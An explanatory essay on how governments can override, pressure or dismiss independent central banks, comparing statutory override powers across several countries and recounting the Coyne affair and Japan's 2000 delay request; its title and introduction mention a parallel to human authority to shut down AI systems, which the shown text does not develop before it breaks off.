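# Override, dismissal and reserve powers over independent central banks, and what they imply for the power to shut down AI

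## What is an independent central bank, and how can a government take its power back?

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets the short-term interest rate on which most other rates depend. Governments used to set that rate themselves or tell the bank what it should be. Over the past four decades, most rich democracies have given the decision to officials whom ministers appoint but do not instruct, and many have kept some legal way of taking it back. They almost never use the most formal of these powers. The reasons matter for monetary policy and for the newer problem of how to let AI systems act on their own while people keep the authority to shut them down.

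### What the bank decides

Commercial banks hold deposits at the central bank. *Models of Central Banking and the Organisation of the Bank of England* (Allen, 2022) describes how the Bank of England used those deposits after 1998 to steer short-term market interest rates. It supplied or withdrew cash, mainly through short-term loans secured on government bonds. The rates that households and firms pay tend to follow market rates. When they rise, people borrow and spend less, so firms hire fewer workers and find it harder to raise prices. A cut has the opposite effects. Control of the rate is politically valuable because a cut before an election can bring jobs early and inflation later. In November 2026, with the latest inflation figure above its 2% target, the Bank raised its policy rate to 4% (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026).

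A central bank has operational independence if it can set interest rates itself to meet a goal set by law or by the government. A bank with goal independence also chooses the goal. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England’s statutory monetary policy objectives*, classify the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank as goal-independent because each chose its own 2% inflation target. The Bank of England has only operational independence. Parliament gives it the objective of price stability, the Treasury defines that objective as a numerical inflation target, and the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet the target. A Treasury official may attend and speak at the committee's meetings but cannot vote.

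Until 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister who heads the Treasury, set interest rates. In the months before the May 1997 election, the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, repeatedly rejected the advice of the Bank of England's governor, Eddie George, to raise them. Clarke may have had good economic reasons, but a saver or a union negotiator had no way to tell whether his reasons were economic or electoral.

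### Why governments give the decision away

The standard argument for delegation holds even if the government is neither cynical nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are standing, its best option is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the levees. The government chooses the best available option at every step, yet the result is worse than if it had been able to bind itself.

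Inflation has the same structure. Firms and workers agree wages and prices in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If inflation then turns out higher, labour is cheaper than anyone planned and firms hire more. In Kydland and Prescott's model unemployment depends only on the surprise:

u = u\* − λ(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, λ is a positive constant, and u\* is the "natural" rate of unemployment, the level when inflation equals what people expected.

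Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, added a simple measure of what society loses in each period:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which includes more jobs and a lower real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that one percentage point of unexpected inflation would cut the real value of the US public debt of 1981 by about $10 billion.

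Suppose a is 1, b is 4, λ is 0.5 and natural unemployment is 5%. The government does best by choosing inflation of b/a, or 4%, whatever the public expects.

| Inflation expected | Inflation delivered | Unemployment | Cost (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 16 |

If people believe a government's promise of zero inflation, the government is tempted by the second row. But people can foresee this temptation, so they expect 4% inflation and the economy settles in the third row, with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Good intentions alone do not get it out again, because if the government delivers zero inflation while the public still expects 4%, unemployment rises to 7% (fourth row).

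Concern for its reputation might instead make a government keep its promise of low inflation. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public responds to a broken promise by expecting the high inflation rate for one period afterwards. In the example, breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 8 now and loses it 8 next period, so a government that gives the next period less weight than this one will still break it. It can keep a weaker promise. If it gives the next period 90% of the weight of this one, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.2%; if it gives it half the weight, the figure is 1.3%. A minister with an election coming is probably closer to the second case.

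The government can also delegate control of the interest rate to people who do not share its temptation, either because the law ties them to a target or because they dislike inflation more than the government does, like the "conservative central banker" the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985.

British inflation averaged 2.5% after independence, compared with 7.3% between 1967 and 1997, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), which opened a parliamentary inquiry into the arrangement. This comparison overstates the effect of independence, because the earlier period includes the high inflation of the 1970s and Britain had already adopted an inflation target in 1992. Allen also says the new model of central banking came after the general fall in inflation in the 1980s. The committee noted that inflation had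 been above target for most of the previous five years.

Delegation does little to lower expected inflation if the government can take back control of the interest rate without penalty whenever it wants 4% inflation. People will go on expecting 4%, whatever the bank intends. Even a modest chance of intervention does damage. Suppose the public in the example sees a one-in-four chance that the government will step in and deliver 4%. They then expect 1%, and a bank that delivers zero pushes unemployment to 5.5%, even though the government hasn't stepped in. The bank's policy has lost credibility, which is the degree to which the public believes that the authorities will carry out the policy they announce.

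Giving up every way to take power back is risky, because central banks make mistakes and can be stubborn about them. Allen cites the historian Harold James, who thought it conceivable that the Treasury, had it still been in charge, would have handled the start of the 2007 financial crisis more skilfully than the Bank of England did. There is also a democratic objection. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher rejected her Chancellor's proposal for an independent Bank, partly because it would look like an abdication by the Chancellor. A power to take decisions back addresses both concerns, but it weakens the promise that made delegation worthwhile. How much depends on how easily, quietly and quickly a government can use that power.

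### Seven ways of taking it back

Governments have more means than the formal override. The table runs roughly from the mildest to the strongest.

| Means | Who acts | How publicly | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefining the target | In the UK, the Treasury | By published letter | At once |
| Political pressure | Any politician | In private or in public | At once, with uncertain effect |
| Choosing new members | The government, in some countries with the legislature's consent | By announcement | Over years, as seats fall vacant |
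| Refusing reappointment | Whoever appoints | Visibly, but often without giving a reason | When a term ends |
| Formal direction | Usually the finance minister or the cabinet | Usually by published order | Within days, once the legal conditions hold |
| Dismissal | The government or head of state, depending on the statute | Openly, and sometimes in court | At once, or after months of litigation |
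| Changing the statute | The legislature | In open debate | Usually months |

Redefining the inflation target is the easiest lawful way for the British government to take back some power over monetary policy. Section 12 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury specify, by written notice, what price stability "is to be taken to consist of". The Treasury must do this at least once every twelve months, publish the notice and lay a copy before Parliament, but Parliament does not vote on it. Salib and Ghazaleh point out that the Act does not require the Chancellor to consult the Bank either, although in practice the two sides coordinate before the letter goes out. A single sentence can set the target, such as the one in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* in which Reeves (2024), as Chancellor, confirmed that it was still 2% on the consumer prices index. *Healey confirms 2% inflation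 target for MPC* (Financial News, 2026) reports that her successor did the same in October 2026.

The Chancellor can change the inflation target by letter. The first target, set in 1997, was 2.5% on an index that left out mortgage interest, and in December 2003 the Chancellor sent a letter replacing it with today's measure. A House of Lords committee concluded in 1999 that a letter must be a valid reading of "price stability", that inflation in high single figures could not be, and that any aim which downgraded price stability would require amending the Act. But Salib and Ghazaleh think a 4% target would be valid, so a Chancellor could lawfully include all of the excess inflation in the example above in the Bank's target.

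The Chancellor could not easily surprise anyone with the letter, because it is public. People who have yet to agree a wage or buy a bond will adjust, so it catches out only those already bound by a contract. That makes it a poor tool for creating jobs by stealth, but a better one for nudging the Bank. From 2011 the letters put more weight on reaching the target over the "medium term", which gave the Bank more room to protect output. In 2013 the Chancellor used the letter to steer the committee towards announcing the likely path of interest rates in advance. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, later wrote that some of his colleagues had worried about "subtle backseat driving".

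The Bank of England told MPs that a yearly remit letter is frequent by international standards and that many other countries review their remits perhaps every five years, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). The Bank still wants to keep the core of the framework.

Political pressure means trying to change monetary policy without using a formal power, for example through private demands, public attacks or threats. When it happens in private, outsiders may never learn of it. In Britain, the government can also apply pressure politely and publicly through an exchange of letters. When inflation is more than one percentage point from target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why, and the Chancellor's reply can say that the Bank plans to bring inflation back too fast or too slowly.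 The economist Charlie Bean estimated in 1998 that inflation would be that far from target 40% to 60% of the time, but the system was in place for ten years before the first letter was needed.

Appointments work more slowly and can change more. When the 1998 Act came into force, the government picked seven of the committee's nine members: the governor and two deputies, whom the Crown appointed on the government's recommendation, and four outside members, whom the Chancellor chose. The Bank chose the other two after consulting the Chancellor (Rodgers, *The Bank of England Act*, 1998). Since the committee decides by majority, a Chancellor who wanted lower rates would need five like-minded members and would have to wait for vacancies. No single appointment would have to look like an attack on independence. In *Captured by crypto* (2026), the journalist Ian Tucker reported that a peer with no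 party affiliation had called for powers to block a political grab for influence at the top of the Bank.

Refusing to reappoint an official uses the same power, but it targets someone whose votes are on record. It may influence that official long before the term ends if they want another one. Limiting officials to a single term removes this influence.

A formal direction, by contrast, replaces the bank's decision with the government's own and leaves the officials in their posts. The Treasury had held a general power to direct the Bank since 1946 but had never used it. The 1998 Act removed monetary policy from that power and gave the Treasury a narrower reserve power over it, which applies only in extreme economic circumstances and needs Parliament's approval. Salib and Ghazaleh also list override powers over the central banks of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and China, but none over the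 Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank or the Bank of Japan.

Dismissal leaves the decision with the bank but changes who makes it. Many statutes allow dismissal only for cause, which means a sufficient reason other than a disagreement over policy. Where removal is at will, the government needs no reason. Dismissing one member of a committee directly changes only one vote, but the other members and the government's lenders will notice the dismissal.

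A legislature can also rewrite the bank's goal or abolish its independence. In 2019 New Zealand's Labour government made employment an equal goal with price stability in the central bank's mandate. After a new government took office in 2023, Parliament restored price stability as the only goal by mid-December. Granting independence took longer in Britain, where the Chancellor announced it by letter on 6 May 1997 and the Act came into force on 1 June 1998. Euro-area governments have much less room because the European Central Bank's independence rests on an EU treaty, which forbids it to take instructions from any government and can be changed only if every member state agrees.

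## What do the laws on overriding a central bank say?

Some statutes let a minister overrule the central bank without telling anyone else. Others require a declared emergency, a public order and a vote in two chambers, and some countries have no override power. These details strongly affect how much a government loses by using the power, through the market reaction, political embarrassment and lost credibility.

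### Britain's emergency power

Section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* gives the Treasury a reserve power over monetary policy. The Treasury must consult the Governor of the Bank before using it, but does not need the Governor's consent and does not have to consult the rest of the Monetary Policy Committee.

The Treasury must then be satisfied that directions on monetary policy are "required in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". Section 19 defines neither phrase. Because the test is the Treasury's own satisfaction, a court would probably ask only whether ministers could reasonably have reached that view, not whether the circumstances really were extreme. The requirement of extreme circumstances still limits ministers more than the public interest requirement does. They can present almost any dispute with the Bank as a matter of public interest, but a government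 that merely wanted cheaper mortgages before an election would struggle to call the circumstances extreme.

Once satisfied, the Treasury puts its directions in an order, which can take effect before Parliament has seen it. The Treasury then lays the order before Parliament, and it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is between sessions or dissolved for an election, or when either House adjourns for more than four days. An order made on the first day of a six-week recess could therefore stand for ten weeks without a vote. The count also stops for most of a general election campaign, when a government has most to gain from a rate cut.

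No order can last longer than three months, because the exceptions for recesses and elections apply only to the 28-day rule. Section 19 has no procedure for extending an order. It does not forbid the Treasury to make a new one, but ministers would have to consult the Governor again, conclude again that the circumstances were extreme, and win two more votes.

While the order is in force, it suspends section 11 of the Act, which contains the Bank's price stability objective. Otherwise the Bank would have two conflicting legal duties, and somebody could ask a court to choose between them. The order can also make "consequential modifications" to the rules on the Monetary Policy Committee. Presumably it could temporarily take the interest rate decision away from the committee, or let the committee keep setting the rate but with a different aim. Section 19 gives the Treasury no power to dismiss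 the committee's members, and their old objective returns automatically when the order ends.

### The wider power of 1946

Before 1998 the Treasury had a far broader power. Section 4(1) of the *Bank of England Act 1946*, which nationalised the Bank, let the Treasury give the Bank any directions that, after consulting the Governor, it thought "necessary in the public interest". The power covered everything the Bank did, and the section contained no emergency test, no duty to publish, no time limit and no role for Parliament. Section 4 also let the Treasury certify that the Bank's recommendations or directions to a commercial bank should stay secret, and the Official Secrets Acts then applied to them.

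Section 10 of the 1998 Act removed monetary policy from the Treasury's general power to direct the Bank of England by adding "except in relation to monetary policy" to the end of section 4(1) of the 1946 Act. The 1946 Act now also excludes the Bank's supervision of commercial banks and insurers and its oversight of clearing houses. The Treasury can still direct the Bank on anything else, on the terms set in 1946.

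India's law has almost the same wording. Section 7 of the *Reserve Bank of India Act 1934* lets the central government give the bank such directions as it considers necessary in the public interest, after consulting the Governor. It is doubtful whether this power still covers interest rates, because in 2016 the Indian parliament added a chapter on monetary policy to the Act. Section 45ZB makes a six-member Monetary Policy Committee responsible for the policy rate, with three members from the bank and three appointed by the government. The heading of section 45Z, which opens the chapter, describes the chapter as overriding the rest of the Act. On the natural reading, the government can no longer use section 7 to set the policy rate, although it could still use it on matters outside the chapter, such as the bank's reserves. This reading seems to be untested.

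### Powers that begin with a disagreement

The laws of Canada, Australia and the post-war Netherlands allowed the government to override the central bank without an emergency, but required it to put its disagreement with the bank in writing.

Section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the finance minister and the Governor to consult regularly on monetary policy. If they still disagree after further consultation, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the Governor a written directive, and the Bank must comply. The directive must be "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period", so the minister has to set out a policy, such as a particular interest rate, rather than simply demand easier money. The minister must also say how long the policy will last, but the Act sets no maximum period. The government must publish the directive at once in the *Canada Gazette*,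 its official newspaper, and lay it before Parliament within fifteen days, or within the first fifteen sitting days if Parliament is away. The Act does not provide for a parliamentary vote on the directive.

The Australian procedure is slower and produces more paper. Section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* applies when the government and the bank's board disagree about whether a policy is "directed to the greatest advantage of the people of Australia". The Treasurer, who is the finance minister, and the board must try to reach agreement. If they fail:

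1. The board immediately gives the Treasurer a written statement about the dispute.
2. The Treasurer may recommend an order to the Governor-General, who acts on the advice of ministers. The order determines the bank's policy.
3. The Treasurer tells the board what the policy is, and also that the government accepts responsibility for it.
4. The board carries out the policy for as long as the order requires.
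5. Within fifteen sitting days, the Treasurer puts the order, a statement by the government and the board's own statement before each House of Parliament.

Fifteen sitting days can span months, because the Australian Parliament sits for only part of the year. Section 11 provides for no vote and sets no limit on how long an order can last.

The government planned to repeal this power as part of its 2024 reform of the bank, but kept it. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* removed only the opening subsection of section 11 and put the duty to keep the government informed in a new section. It also created a Monetary Policy Board whose members have "complete discretion" and take no direction from anyone, including the government. That discretion is still subject to the override, because the sentence granting it begins "Subject to this Act", and section 11 is part of the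 Act.

The reform also left a mismatch between the board's mandate and the test for an override. The new board has to aim at price stability and full employment, while the test is still the greatest advantage of the people. The government could therefore lawfully overrule a board that is doing exactly what its mandate requires.

The Dutch Bank Act of 1948 added an appeal. The finance minister could direct De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, when he thought this necessary to coordinate its policy with the government's, but he first had to hear an advisory body called the Bank Council. If the bank's governing board objected, it could appeal to the Crown, which in practice meant the whole cabinet. If the cabinet backed the minister, the government had to publish the decision and the bank's objections, unless publication would harm the national interest. The cabinet was unlikely to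 be neutral, since its members were the minister's colleagues, but the minister could not defeat an appeal alone, and the public would normally see the bank's objections.

### New Zealand: overriding the goal

In New Zealand the government can override the central bank's goal but not its choice of interest rate. Section 12 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* allowed ministers, by a formal cabinet order, to direct the bank to pursue an economic objective other than stable prices for up to twelve months. They could extend the order repeatedly, by up to twelve months each time. The minister had to publish the order and lay it before the House of Representatives as soon as practicable. The bank's existing policy targets then lapsed, and the minister and the Governor had thirty days to agree on new ones, which gave the Governor some say in the numerical target for the new objective.

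The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* replaced this with section 125, which keeps the twelve-month limit and the extensions. An order can now replace price stability or add another objective to it, and the House can disallow the order. The minister alone now issues the "remit" that contains the targets, which the minister and the Governor used to set jointly.

The bank's committee still decides how to pursue the new objective, so a minister who wants a half-point interest rate cut next week cannot order one. The minister can order the bank to aim at employment, but the committee decides whether a cut would help.

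Both Acts also address a way a government might avoid the override procedure. The minister can direct the bank to trade foreign currency to move the exchange rate, and under the 2021 Act can sometimes delay publishing that direction. A government could use this power to loosen monetary policy quietly, because a weaker currency helps exporters and raises import prices. But if the bank considers the direction inconsistent with price stability, it can decline to follow it unless the government changes the objective by an order that must be made public.

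### Powers to delay, and no power at all

Germany's Bundesbank Act of 1957 made the central bank independent of government instructions. Ministers could attend meetings of its governing council and propose motions, but they could not vote. They could make the council postpone a decision for up to two weeks, after which it was free to go ahead.

Japan's government can only ask its central bank to delay a decision. Under Article 19 of the *Bank of Japan Act* (1997), the finance minister and the minister for economic and fiscal policy, or officials they send, may attend meetings on monetary policy, make proposals, and request that the Policy Board put off a vote until its next meeting. The nine-member board then votes on the request, so the government needs majority support on the board to get even a short delay. The board must also publish an outline of each meeting's discussion, so a refusal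 would probably become public.

In the euro area, Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans instructions to the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks, and it commits governments not to try to influence members of their decision-making bodies. The president of the EU's council of ministers may attend meetings of the ECB's Governing Council and submit a motion for discussion, but cannot vote or delay a decision.

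The Federal Reserve Act gives the US president and the Treasury no power to direct, delay or veto a decision on interest rates. The Treasury Secretary had a seat on the Federal Reserve Board until Congress abolished the seat in the Banking Act of 1935. The Federal Reserve Act still protects powers that the Secretary holds under other laws. Where a power of the Board appears to conflict with one of these, the Board must exercise it under the Secretary's "supervision and control". This resembles an override, but it does not cover interest rates, because setting them is not one of the Secretary's powers. Congress can change the Federal Reserve's instructions by passing a law, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

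### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | Publicity | Role of parliament | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1946 | Public interest | Treasury, after consulting the Governor | No duty to publish | None | None |
| UK, 1998 | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Treasury, after consulting the Governor | Treasury lays the order before Parliament | Both Houses must approve within 28 days, not counting recesses | Three months |
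| Canada | Difference of opinion after consultation | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Immediate, in the official gazette | Receives the directive; no vote | Whatever period the directive specifies |
| Australia | Difference of opinion over the people's "greatest advantage" | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Order and both sides' statements, within 15 sitting days | Receives the documents; no vote | None |
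| New Zealand, 1989 | None stated | Cabinet, by formal order | Gazette, as soon as practicable | Receives the order | 12 months, renewable |
| New Zealand, 2021 | None stated | Cabinet, by formal order | Gazette and legislation website | House can disallow | 12 months, renewable |
| India, section 7 | Public interest; probably no longer covers the policy rate | Central government, after consulting the Governor | No duty to publish in the section | None in the section | None |
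| Netherlands, 1948 | Need to coordinate policy | Finance minister; cabinet on appeal | Decision and bank's objections after a failed appeal, with an exception for the national interest | None | None |
| Germany, 1957 (delay only) | None stated | Ministers attending the meeting | No duty to publish | None | Two weeks |
| Japan (request for delay only) | None stated | The bank's own board | Outline of the meeting | None | Until the next meeting |
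| Euro area | No power | – | – | Member states can only change the treaty | – |
| United States | No executive power | – | – | Congress can change the law | – |

### What the conditions do to the cost

A government will use an override only if it expects to gain more than it loses, and the conditions in these statutes affect both the gain and the loss.

Publication reduces the government's gain from surprise inflation because a public order, like the Chancellor's remit letter, catches out only people already bound by contracts. In the earlier numerical example, unexpected inflation of 4% was worth 8 to the government. Suppose now that the government must publish its order, and that contracts assuming zero inflation fix half of all wages and prices. At 4% inflation, the harm is still 8, but the benefit of surprising half the economy is also 8, so the government gains nothing. It does best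 by aiming for 2%, where the benefit is 4 and the harm is 2, for a gain of 2. In this example, publication removes three quarters of the gain, before any political damage. With a secret direction, which the 1946 Act allowed, a government could have kept the full 8 until people noticed prices rising.

Publication also makes an order politically riskier, especially where the bank's objections are published with it. In Australia the opposition would have a document from the country's leading monetary economists explaining why the Treasurer is wrong. The Australia Institute, a think tank, concluded in *RBA Reform Bill* (2024) that the override does not reduce the bank's independence and only makes disputes transparent. According to a Parliament of Australia committee report, an official review in 2023 had taken the opposite view, that keeping the power at all put the independence of monetary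 policy at risk. The Australia Institute is right about a government that goes through with an order, but its argument is weaker for a Treasurer who only hints at one in private, because section 11 does not require anyone to publish a hint.

A government can less easily blame the bank later if the law requires it to give specific orders, as in Canada, or to accept responsibility, as in Australia. If the minister has ordered a rate of 2% for six months and inflation rises, voters know that the minister chose the rate. A minister can avoid blame more easily in New Zealand, where the government chooses the goal and the bank chooses the rate, so each can blame the other for a bad result.

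The British emergency test discourages overrides in normal times. To cut rates for electoral reasons, the Treasury would have to announce that the economy was in extreme circumstances, and investors who believed it might sell the pound and government bonds. In a real emergency, such as a war or the collapse of the banking system, investors would already know, so the announcement would do much less harm. The Canadian test, a "difference of opinion", does not distinguish between the two cases, so a minister would use the same procedure in a banking collapse as in a quarrel over a quarter of a percentage point.

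Time limits also restrict opportunistic overrides more than those made in a genuine crisis. An interest rate cut that must end within three months does little to lower the rate on a five-year mortgage or business loan, because lenders expect the Bank to reverse it. The cut also has little time to affect employment, since changes in interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect. In a genuine crisis, a firm end date can limit the loss of credibility, because the law gives the public a reason to expect normal policy to return. Renewable orders, such as New Zealand's, offer less reassurance.

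Each additional person who has to agree to an override makes a refusal more likely. If the cabinet must approve it, the finance minister's colleagues share the risk and can veto the plan. A parliamentary vote adds a public debate, although a government with a secure majority will usually win in the lower house. The House of Lords is a bigger obstacle for a British government, which often lacks a majority there. The Parliament Acts, which let the Commons overrule the Lords on most bills, do not apply to orders of this kind. However, the Lords very rarely reject such orders and might be especially reluctant to do so in an emergency. The order would also have been in force for days or weeks before they voted, so rejecting it would mean a second abrupt change of policy.

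Consultation gives the Governor advance warning and time to threaten to resign, even though it looks like the weakest condition because the government can ignore the Governor's advice. Markets would learn more from a resignation over an override than from any document laid before Parliament, and no statute in the table can prevent the Governor from resigning.

Some provisions make an override easier. In Britain, the suspension of section 11 spares the Bank a conflict of legal duties and the government a possible court case. In Australia, the government formally accepts responsibility, which is a burden for the Treasurer but makes it easier for the board to obey without seeming to have changed its mind. US law has no override clause, so a president who wants a different interest rate has to persuade Congress to change the law, persuade the Federal Reserve's officials to change their minds,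 or try to replace them.

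## Has a government ever used its override power?

No government has used its override power in Canada, Britain or Australia. Desroches, Kozicki and Simon write in *Monetary Policy Governance*, a 2024 Bank of Canada staff paper, that the Canadian directive power "has never been exercised". Salib and Ghazaleh say the same of Britain's section 19 power in a January 2025 paper, as did the 2023 official review of Australia's central bank of the section 11 power there. New Zealand's governments changed their central bank's goal in 2019 and 2023 by amending the Act rather than issuing an override order.

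Two other governments began the formal process. In 2000, Japan's government asked its central bank to delay a vote, and the bank refused. In 2018, India's government reportedly opened the consultation that must precede a direction, but it did not issue one. Canada has an override because of a dispute in 1961, when the government had no such power and tried to remove the governor instead.

### The Coyne affair

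James Coyne became governor of the Bank of Canada in January 1955. Canada let its dollar float at the time, unlike nearly every other industrial country, so the Bank could set interest rates to suit the Canadian economy instead of defending an exchange rate. Coyne's priority was keeping inflation down. Unemployment rose from 3.4% in 1956 to 7.2% in 1961. According to *A History of the Canadian Dollar*, John Diefenbaker's Conservative government concluded that it could not count on Coyne to support an expansionary policy.

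The law did not say what should happen if the government and the governor disagreed. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2008) quotes Donald Fleming, in opposition in 1956, insisting that a government could not shed its responsibility for the Bank's actions. But as finance minister in 1961, Fleming said that the government had no power over the Bank and "is not responsible for its actions".

Coyne made matters worse. He gave no speeches between June 1957 and October 1959, but he had given fourteen by June 1961, and the Bank began to attack government deficits in its annual reports. In February 1961 he sent Fleming a memorandum recommending action in fifteen areas of economic policy, and he later made his tax and spending proposals public. The two men corresponded frequently but never met to coordinate their policies. Academic economists had also turned against Coyne, and 29 of them signed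 a letter calling for his dismissal.

The quarrel became personal over Coyne's pension, which the Bank's directors had raised from $12,000 to $25,000 a year in February 1960. Coyne later called the pension issue an excuse. On 30 May 1961 the government asked him to resign, and he refused. He held office during "good behaviour", and a disagreement over interest rates was not misconduct. So on 23 June the government introduced a one-sentence bill declaring his post vacant.

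The House of Commons passed the bill on 7 July 1961, but the opposition Liberals controlled the Senate. Coyne told a Senate committee on 10 July that the dispute depended on when a governor ought to resign early and what counts as a lack of good behaviour. The committee found no misconduct, and the full Senate agreed on 13 July. Coyne then resigned because he regarded the vote as a vindication.

Was his policy really too tight? Siklos estimated how the Bank had been setting interest rates, using economic figures as officials saw them at the time and not as statisticians later revised them. His equation was of this kind:

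i = c + γ₁π + γ₂y + ρi₋₁

Here i is the short-term interest rate, c is a constant, π is inflation, y is the gap between the economy's output and its capacity, and i₋₁ is the previous quarter's interest rate. The two γ terms measure how strongly the Bank reacted to inflation and to output, and ρ measures how slowly it changed course. The equation, estimated on the figures available at the end of 1959, implies that the Bank was aiming for a long-run interest rate of 11% after inflation, compared with a typical estimate of a little over 4%. The 11% figure is very imprecise because the estimates use between 23 and 44 quarters of data. Siklos concludes that policy was too tight for about two quarters, after which the Bank quickly loosened it. He judges the case against Coyne "not proven", a verdict used in Scottish courts.

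If that is right, the Bank had already corrected most of its mistake before the government moved against Coyne. The bigger change in policy after June 1961 was to the exchange rate, which the government could influence without the Bank's agreement. Fleming announced in his June budget that he would push the dollar down, and it fell from about US$1.01 to US$0.97. In May 1962 the government fixed it at US$0.925, but investors doubted that the new rate would last. The Conservatives lost their majority in an election on 18 June. Six days later the government, which had driven Coyne out a year earlier for keeping money too tight, had to announce tighter fiscal and monetary policy, import surcharges and US$1,050 million of foreign support.

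Coyne lost his job, and the government came out with a good deal less authority. The devaluation probably did more than the affair to cause the crisis of 1962. An override might have spared both sides this damage. Coyne had said publicly that the government must be supreme in economic policy, and that a governor who could not in good conscience carry out its wishes should resign. In early June 1961, days after refusing to resign, he was still offering to cooperate with the government's exchange rate policy once it chose one.

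### Rasminsky's terms and the law of 1967

Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, had represented Canada on the boards of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. While the government was considering him for the post, he told it how he thought the relationship should work, and on 31 July 1961, a week after taking office, he published those views. Rasminsky (1961) asked for two principles to go into the law:

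1. In the ordinary course of events, the Bank is responsible for monetary policy.
2. If the government disapproves of the Bank's policy, it has "the right and the responsibility" to direct the Bank to follow another.

Rasminsky intended the power for a serious and persistent conflict that long efforts on both sides had failed to settle. A government that used it would take direct responsibility for the policy, and a governor who could not accept that policy would have a duty to resign. He also suggested regular meetings between the governor and the minister.

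The central banker who asked for a power to overrule him stood to gain from it. It removed the excuse that Fleming had used, because a minister who can issue a directive and doesn't has in effect accepted the Bank's policy and can't tell voters that it is none of the government's business. The power also gave the Bank an answer to private pressure, because a governor could reply that a minister who felt strongly enough should put the demand in writing.

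A royal commission later endorsed the arrangement, and Parliament added the directive power to the Bank of Canada Act in 1967. The Act did not require the governor to resign after receiving a directive. But according to *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025), the understanding was that the governor would resign immediately, so a minister who issued a directive would also have to find a new governor.

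Canadian politicians have continued to disagree with the Bank of Canada without using the override power. In the early 1990s the incoming finance minister, Paul Martin, had a dispute with Governor John Crow, and Crow left when his term ended. Siklos says the clearer law is part of the reason there has not been another Coyne affair. In September 2023 the finance minister and three provincial premiers commented publicly on the Bank's decision to hold its rate at 5%.

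That episode was one reason Kronick and colleagues want to make the power harder to use. They consider four options. Leaving the law alone would preserve a check on a governor who persistently misses the target, but would also let a government order whatever suits it politically. Abolishing the power would leave dismissal as the government's main remedy, and a contested dismissal could take months. Allowing a directive only after the Bank had missed its inflation target for some time would require writing the target into the Act. They prefer the fourth option, requiring the minister to put the directive to Parliament as a motion, so that the opposition could attack it and markets could react before it took effect.

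This would deter an opportunistic minister. But it could do harm in a real emergency, because investors would start selling as soon as they saw the motion, while the Bank was still following the old policy.

### Japan, August 2000

The Bank of Japan had held its policy rate at virtually zero since February 1999, and by the summer of 2000 most of its board wanted to raise it. In July the board put off the decision for a month because it was unsure about jobs and household income. In the next figures, unemployment fell for the second month in a row and summer bonuses rose for the first time in four years, according to Web Japan, an information site sponsored by the foreign ministry.

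The government thought the recovery was still too weak. It also had a financial interest in low rates because it was expected to issue more than 90 trillion yen in bonds the following fiscal year, according to The Japan Times' *Welcome end to the zero-rate policy* (2000). Two days before the August meeting, Prime Minister Yoshiro Mori publicly pressed the bank to keep its policy unchanged. According to The Japan Times' *Finance chief may fight interest rate hike* (2000), Finance Minister Kiichi Miyazawa said his ministry might use its legal right to ask for a postponement.

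On 11 August the government's representatives made the request. The board rejected it by majority vote, then voted seven to two to raise the rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Markets stayed calm. A commentary in The Japan Times blamed the government for poor communication and argued that Miyazawa should have gone to the meeting to demand the delay in person.

The government's forecast proved better. The economist Takatoshi Ito calls the rate rise a mistake, because the economy went into recession two months later and deflation got much worse. In March 2001 the bank returned to a zero rate and added quantitative easing, supplying commercial banks with more cash than they needed. The quarter-point rise did not help, but it probably did not cause the recession on its own, since the worldwide boom in technology shares was collapsing at the time.

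The formal power failed, and policy moved a quarter of a point against the government's wishes and stayed there for seven months. Most of the damage was to the bank's reputation. The government was publicly defeated but turned out to be right. This case is the best argument here for a real override, because Japan's elected government correctly saw an error coming and had no legal means of stopping it. Even the delay it asked for might not have been enough, because the board would have voted again in September, before the recession that Ito describes had begun.

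The refusal may have made later governments more cautious. When the board considered another rate rise in February 2007, the government's representatives did not ask for a delay, although some people in the ruling parties objected to it. The Japan Economic Foundation quotes the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, as saying that any monetary policy decision "is up to the BOJ".

### India, 2018

In India the dispute was only partly about monetary policy. By the autumn of 2018 Narendra Modi's government wanted the Reserve Bank of India to ease its lending restrictions on weak state-owned banks and supply more cash to non-bank lenders struggling after the finance company IL&FS defaulted. It also wanted softer rules on bad loans to power companies and a larger share of the central bank's reserves. The government's power of direction under section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act plausibly covered all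 these demands, even if it no longer applied to the policy rate.

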